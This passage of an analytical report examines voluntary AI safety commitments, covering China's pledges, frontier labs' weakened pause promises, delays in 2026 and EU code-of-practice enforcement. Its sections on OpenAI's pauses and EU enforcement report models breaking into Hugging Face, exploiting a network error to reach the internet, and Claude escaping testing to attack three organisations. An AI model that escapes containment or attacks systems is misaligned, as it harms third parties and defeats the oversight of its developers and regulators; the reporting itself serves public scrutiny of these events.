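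### China's own commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, the China AI Industry Alliance released its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax.

The six commitments are to set up safety teams and manage risks, test models, protect data, secure infrastructure, be open about models, and do safety research. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul text directly inspired them, since some of the wording is identical. The two lists still differ in important ways:

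| Subject | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders for severe threats | Red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for uses such as healthcare and finance |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines that the company sets |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures, abilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |
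| Security | Mainly unreleased model weights | Training data, users' data, hardware and software |
| Openly released models | No specific item | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese list is more practical about everyday security. It includes detecting poisoned training data and planning for emergencies in companies' computer systems. Its line on open models also fills a gap, because DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of theirs. But it lacks the central idea of the Seoul commitments, a level of danger that a company promises in advance not to exceed.

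Singer suggests a political reason for this. The Chinese government wants AI to boost the economy, and after its earlier crackdown on technology companies it doesn't want to seem to overregulate them, an impression that red lines might give.

The Chinese commitments are also voluntary in a slightly different sense. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted them, and the ministry also guides the alliance. An earlier pledge by the alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably sign because it expects the commitments to become law, or because refusing a ministry's think tank seems unwise.

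### What Chinese companies have disclosed

By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices under the six headings. That is a higher share than the 12 of 20 companies that published frameworks after Seoul, but the task was easier because a company could describe what it already did without setting any limits. CAICT also helped write the commitments and oversees follow-up, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

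That same month, CAICT and several other institutions presented an expanded version at a conference in Shanghai. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduced the text. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and asks companies to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But it drops a line from the 2024 version about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. It is therefore somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse and further from them on loss of control.

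It is unclear who signed the new version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commenting on the article objected that the new text was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report instead that five new companies signed the updated text. CAICT counts its 22 companies as signatories of the original, which fits the reader's account better. Either way, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of a retreat.

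DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could replicate themselves or help with cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

Some outside testing does take place. Zhang and colleagues describe a CAICT study that tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. CAICT has since invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect bad results can opt out.

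### Why three companies signed abroad and published nothing

The Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but Elmgren and colleagues found that none had fulfilled them. Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China have published a framework. Three companies are a small sample, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

Chinese law is probably part of the explanation. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A Chinese developer therefore answers to an outside body that can block a model, and may see little use in publishing limits of its own. The Future of Life Institute criticised Zhipu for deferring to the government on the most extreme risks, calling this "complete passivity".

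These rules do not cover the same dangers, though. Companies must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, mainly concerning content, fairness, individual rights and reliability. As China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out, the regulator's idea of safety is very different from that of Western AI companies. A model could pass the assessment and still give useful advice on making a pathogen, so the law doesn't replace a framework, even if it may explain why a company didn't adopt one.

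Lack of time is a weaker explanation. 01.AI and MiniMax apparently joined just before the deadline, too late to finish a framework that week, but they still had none ten months later. They have also had a Chinese framework to copy since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a detailed one for other developers to use. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

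The three Chinese companies may have published no frameworks mainly because they had less to lose than Western developers. The Seoul text has no penalty for missing the deadline, and their government had other priorities. Journalists and campaigners were counting Western developers' frameworks, and some of those developers expected regulators to ask for one. Money and staff may also matter, since Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi have not published frameworks either, though Magic, a small start-up, has.

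That could change if China's rules change. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and the national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks would fit the plan's prevention stage and want regulators to make the frameworks compulsory for the leading developers.

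## The promise to stop, and what became of it

The Seoul commitments contain a more burdensome promise than any of the other sets of commitments. In the extreme, a company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. A company that kept this promise could lose the money it had spent on the model, the revenue it expected, and perhaps its place among the leading developers.

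The text published by the UK government makes no exception for competition, so the promise still applies if a rival releases something just as dangerous. But each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether a model would exceed them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 all four had weakened or voided their own pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached a dangerous level, and some had made those pledges depend on what competitors do.

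### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's promise to pause predates the Seoul summit. PC Gamer quotes the first version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as implicitly requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than its safety procedures. By version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the promise was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

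Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Keeping risks acceptable at every level of ability is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

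This makes little difference for some dangers. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections on models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, and it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for that danger.

Starting with models that could automate AI research, Anthropic commits to less than it thinks developers should have to do. It thinks a developer of such a model should have to make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, and test its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that this will be enough.

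Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its rivals and apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
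| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a careless competitor with an equally capable model. That may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in it. Even the promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead requires clear evidence about companies that keep their plans secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

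The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

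Anthropic could therefore report that a model is dangerous, argue that it adds little danger given rivals' models, and release it without breaking its policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, a freedom that companies without a policy also have.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

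Anthropic also gave a scientific reason in its announcement. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

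Anthropic's third reason is that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its top safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

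The argument about competition is fairly strong, since a pause by one of several evenly matched companies might do little for the world's safety. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change is that it had hoped governments would join in by the time its models became dangerous, and they did not. The scientific argument is a weaker reason to drop a duty to stop, because uncertainty about whether a model can help make a weapon is also a reason for caution. Anthropic says it did add protections in such doubtful cases, which was manageable at the levels it had reached.

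In the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is replacing hard barriers with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it amended its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor.

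The old policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it complied by building increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Mowshowitz, though critical, accepts both claims. If they are true, the binding version led to safety measures that would not otherwise have been adopted, which makes its removal a bigger loss.

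Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, accused them of planning to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His accusation goes further than Anthropic's wording, since the company still promises some protections whatever its rivals do. But he is partly right about the most capable models, because the policy allows Anthropic to release one that it considers risky. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

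### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's promise changed earlier and less visibly. In December 2023 OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such ceiling. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This still implies that OpenAI must stop if no safeguard is good enough, but the company's leaders decide what counts as sufficient.

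OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

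Public notice is a useful condition because announcing weaker protections would be embarrassing. The condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add fairly little danger, so OpenAI could often meet the condition exactly when it wanted to use the clause.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, concluded that the document was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded that the framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices. A guarantee is a high standard for a voluntary document, though, and OpenAI could still follow the framework even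 if it is not bound to do so.

Google DeepMind tied its promises to rivals' actions a year before Anthropic did. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model reached its warning level before protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

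In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique, so the promise could cease to apply even if the framework stayed the same.

The Future of Life Institute counts both companies among those that have retreated, and urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

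By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. The institute points out that these endorsements apply only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

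### What the Future of Life Institute's grades add

The institute's Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Two areas are especially relevant here. Information sharing covers what companies publish, how they report incidents and their positions on safety laws. Existential safety covers their strategy for the most extreme risks, how they monitor and control their own models, and their safety research.

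| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Zhipu | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Every company did better on information sharing, by two full letter grades in Anthropic's case. The White House scores show a similar pattern, since all 16 companies described what their models could do but few published tests for severe dangers.

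However, the grades don't clearly separate a company's willingness from its ability. The reviewers used an absolute standard and judged even the constructive attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate". Nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still get a D. By contrast, any company that wants to do a good job of publishing its model's instructions can do so.

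The institute also has a stake in the debate because it campaigns for regulation. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute also organised. Another covers how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A company may therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The reviewers are outsiders, but they chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much these indicators mattered.

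The evidence is also uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while the reviewers graded the other four companies on public material alone. Those four ranked lowest overall, which could be due to poor public documentation as easily as to the missing answers. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

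### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

A promise can also fail while its wording stays the same. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The commitment looked unusually good because it was demanding and specified an amount and a deadline.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

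The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a company's supply can grow enormously in four years. If OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, the company could keep its word while giving the team only 2% of the new total. Computing power is much easier to measure than the danger of a model, but only people inside OpenAI could see how much the team was getting.

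### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest planned such run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many other projects related to Astra or to cyberattacks had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was Critical and said it planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

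These pauses are evidence that the 2025 framework had some effect, because it required safeguards during the development of a Critical model and OpenAI did stop work to strengthen those safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in might have forced a pause even without the framework. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as its models approached the thresholds, although the changes it described made its safeguards stricter.

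On 20 September a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited this as an example of how the company delays models that need more time to meet its safety standards.

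By then OpenAI required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also held models back after it dropped its promise to pause. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had withheld a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay began in the same month as the new policy, which did not clearly require it.

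By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that risk prevention needed time to catch up. Around the same time, Anthropic announced temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

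Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it exempted safety research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100. Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

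Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. It adds that the news was partly old, because in October Anthropic's filing for its share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The author still believes the delay took place, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

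Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors weren't worried about the cost of the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to estimate how much difference the measures would make. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model suggests that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

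The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more and more of the research. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Using the same model, the group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. All these figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

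So a six-week wait may be expensive for Anthropic but do little to postpone the danger. Lifland thinks even the longer wait is too short, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, during negotiations for that agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, which makes it broader than anything in the company's current policy, and its only threshold is the company's own belief. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Anthropic would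 recognise that AI could not be built safely, or why it would then stop.

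## The EU code of practice: signing by chapter

Amodei's promise to stop depends only on Anthropic's own judgement. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union published on 10 July 2025, also commits developers to stop when a model's risks become unacceptable, but it is backed by the AI Act, a law that a regulator can enforce. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not it signs.

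### The three chapters

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code in three chapters, which a company can sign separately.

| Chapter | Who it is for | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | Document each model on a standard form, keep the form for ten years, and share it on request |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Collect training data lawfully, respect owners' opt-outs, and handle complaints |
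| Safety and security | Providers of the most advanced models | Write a safety framework, test for severe risks, protect the model, and report serious incidents |

The transparency chapter mostly requires companies to fill out a form about their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers a model's intended uses, training methods, data sources, and use of energy and computing power. The code encourages companies to publish this information but only requires them to give it to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, and to businesses that build on the model.

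The copyright chapter interferes more with how a company gathers data. A signatory's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) must not get around paywalls, and they must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. They must also obey the machine-readable files in which website owners state what crawlers may collect.

The safety chapter sets out a detailed procedure for the kind of safety framework described in the Seoul commitments. A signatory must give the AI Office its complete framework within five business days of finalising it, and a report on each model before release. It must also tell the AI Office within two days about a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only when this helps to reduce risks.

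### What a signature is worth

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. The AI Office will also focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter.

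A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the code's, so refusing to sign may save less work than it seems to. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

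Following the copyright chapter doesn't guarantee that a company complies with copyright law, because the courts decide that. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its legal duties remain.

### Who signed what

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
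| Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Mistral had stayed out of the EU AI Pact but may have found the code more useful because it helps them meet a legal duty. Google's parent company signed despite worrying that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties for model developers" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). He also said that this overreach would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

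Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis, because the code specifies much that the law leaves open, such as free access for outside evaluators. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to follow, since Meta now has to persuade the AI Office with its own methods, without knowing beforehand whether the office will accept them.

xAI announced its partial signature the day before the first list came out. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI therefore has to satisfy the law on transparency and copyright in some other way.

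No large Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list. The law still applies to them, and the Commission has since sent questions to Chinese companies as well.

The list has also shrunk, from about 26 companies on 1 August 2025 to 21 plus xAI in a copy from September 2026. All seven signatories that Kroet named in 2025 remain, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, so the departures seem to be mostly smaller companies. For example, the European Commission listed Accexible in April 2026 but not in September.

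The Commission's list gives no reasons for these changes. Some companies may have withdrawn, but others may have stayed signatories and left the list, since the Commission names only companies that agree to be named. The code was also open to companies that might provide a model in future, and a start-up that dropped such plans would gain little from staying. The start of enforcement in August 2026 may have led a few to withdraw, though Accexible's disappearance from the list around that time is weak evidence for this.

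### Outside evaluation

The code requires developers of the most advanced models to give enough independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards. This does not apply where an equally safe model is available. Developers must publish how they select evaluators and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith and handle their findings responsibly. They must normally let evaluators publish within 30 business days.

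This went well beyond common practice. Half of the White House signatories had not shown that they used outside testers, and none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised evaluators this freedom to publish.

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic still required participants in their weapons-related bounties to get consent before publishing, a much stricter rule than the code's 30-day default. This may not break the code, which allows longer delays when publication would increase a severe risk, and bounty participants may not be among the evaluators it covers.

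### Security for model weights

Signatories must protect their most advanced models with strong digital and physical security until they publicly release or retire them. The White House commitments included a similar item, to which Wang and colleagues gave their lowest scores. The 2025 frameworks varied widely on security. Amazon's was detailed, while xAI, which signed this chapter, had a vague one.

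The Commission gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that a signatory might not finish immediately after signing. In such cases, the AI Office would assume good faith and help the company, and would not necessarily treat the delay as a breach. The Commission justified this leniency by saying that the code had only just come out, which was a fair reason in August 2025 but a much less persuasive one by the end of 2026.

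Companies can also keep more of this work confidential than under the White House commitments. They can describe their defences to the AI Office, which can check them, without publishing anything that would help a thief.

### Stopping when the risk is too high

A signatory may proceed with development and release only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do and someone may get around the safeguards.

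Most developers had no such system when the code came out, because the thresholds in their frameworks were rarely measurable.

This measure also conflicts with the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI now allow themselves in response to less careful rivals, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the code includes none. The companies could probably reconcile their exceptions with the code by arguing that a risk is acceptable if rivals' models already create it. Each company still sets its own limit, as it did under the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

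A fourth measure in the code, which would have been easier to adopt years ago, requires companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Few of the 2025 frameworks named a risk officer or a formal risk committee. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this measure needed clarification more than the neighbouring ones on resources and risk culture, and it includes a detailed checklist. It came out in October, more than a year after the first companies had signed.

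### Do signatories behave differently?

OpenAI has published a comparison of its safety practices with the code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on the comparison on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. A company's own account can show how it interprets the code, but it is poor evidence of compliance.

Two independent studies compare signatories with other developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that signatories averaged 11.2 points more than five non-signatories. The study came out about four months after the first signatures, so the gap probably reflects which companies chose to sign more than any effect of the code. The two groups' scores also overlapped. AI21 Labs scored well without having signed. xAI scored poorly, and it counted as a signatory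 even though it had refused the transparency chapter.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found signatories ahead by an even smaller margin. In both studies the lead came mostly from information that helps customers, such as a model's intended uses or its licence. *MÖVE* found no comparable lead on training data, bias, or energy and computing power, and advised public buyers not to treat a signature as evidence of thorough documentation.

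The transparency chapter lets signatories keep much of this information from the public, so these results don't show that they broke their promises. The results are consistent with the British scores of 2023, in which none of the six companies let outsiders examine their training data.

The code may have influenced which risks companies consider. Google's latest safety framework at the time of the transparency index covered harmful manipulation, which the code also treats as a systemic risk. Google could have added this risk for other reasons, but the match is fairly close.

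### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with developers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes these as the first tool of choice.

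If talks fail, the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require protections, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. That seems very few for checking every leading developer.

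Campaigners wanted the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Joana Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. The Commission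 also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the second group as companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. But Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions, even though both had signed the full code.

In the most serious cases so far, models escaped from tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers such escapes.

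Some lawyers think the EU rules cover only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed with the official, the code's promises about models still in development would have much less legal force.

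The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and later requested more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

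A regulator that relies on written answers has to trust the companies to some extent. Uuk also describes an open letter from three non-profits, which complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to verify those declarations. The Commission has started to address this. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

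### Did xAI take the cheapest chapter?

xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency chapter, which would have taken much less work. The transparency chapter requires filling in a form, while the safety chapter requires running evaluations, securing model weights and preparing a report before each release. xAI's choice therefore doesn't fit the explanation that companies adopt whatever takes the least work.

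xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter makes more sense given the legal risks and future restrictions that the other chapters could bring. Records of training data could help copyright owners in court, and the rules on web crawling restrict what a company can train on. xAI had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and was about to release the final version, so part of the work for the safety chapter was already under way.

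Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the copyright chapter even though they also train on huge amounts of data and face similar legal risks, which weakens this explanation. It also defines burden so broadly that almost any choice can be made to look like the least burdensome one afterwards. xAI may have been sincere when it said that it supported safety rules and objected to the others.

xAI's later conduct suggests that the safety chapter had not yet been much of a burden to it. The chapter requires a company to stop if a model's risks are unacceptable. When the Future of Life Institute graded xAI in July 2026, the company still had no procedure for doing this. The grading used evidence from before the AI Office could impose fines.

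## Three short pledges of 2026: New Delhi, the White House accord and Dumfries House

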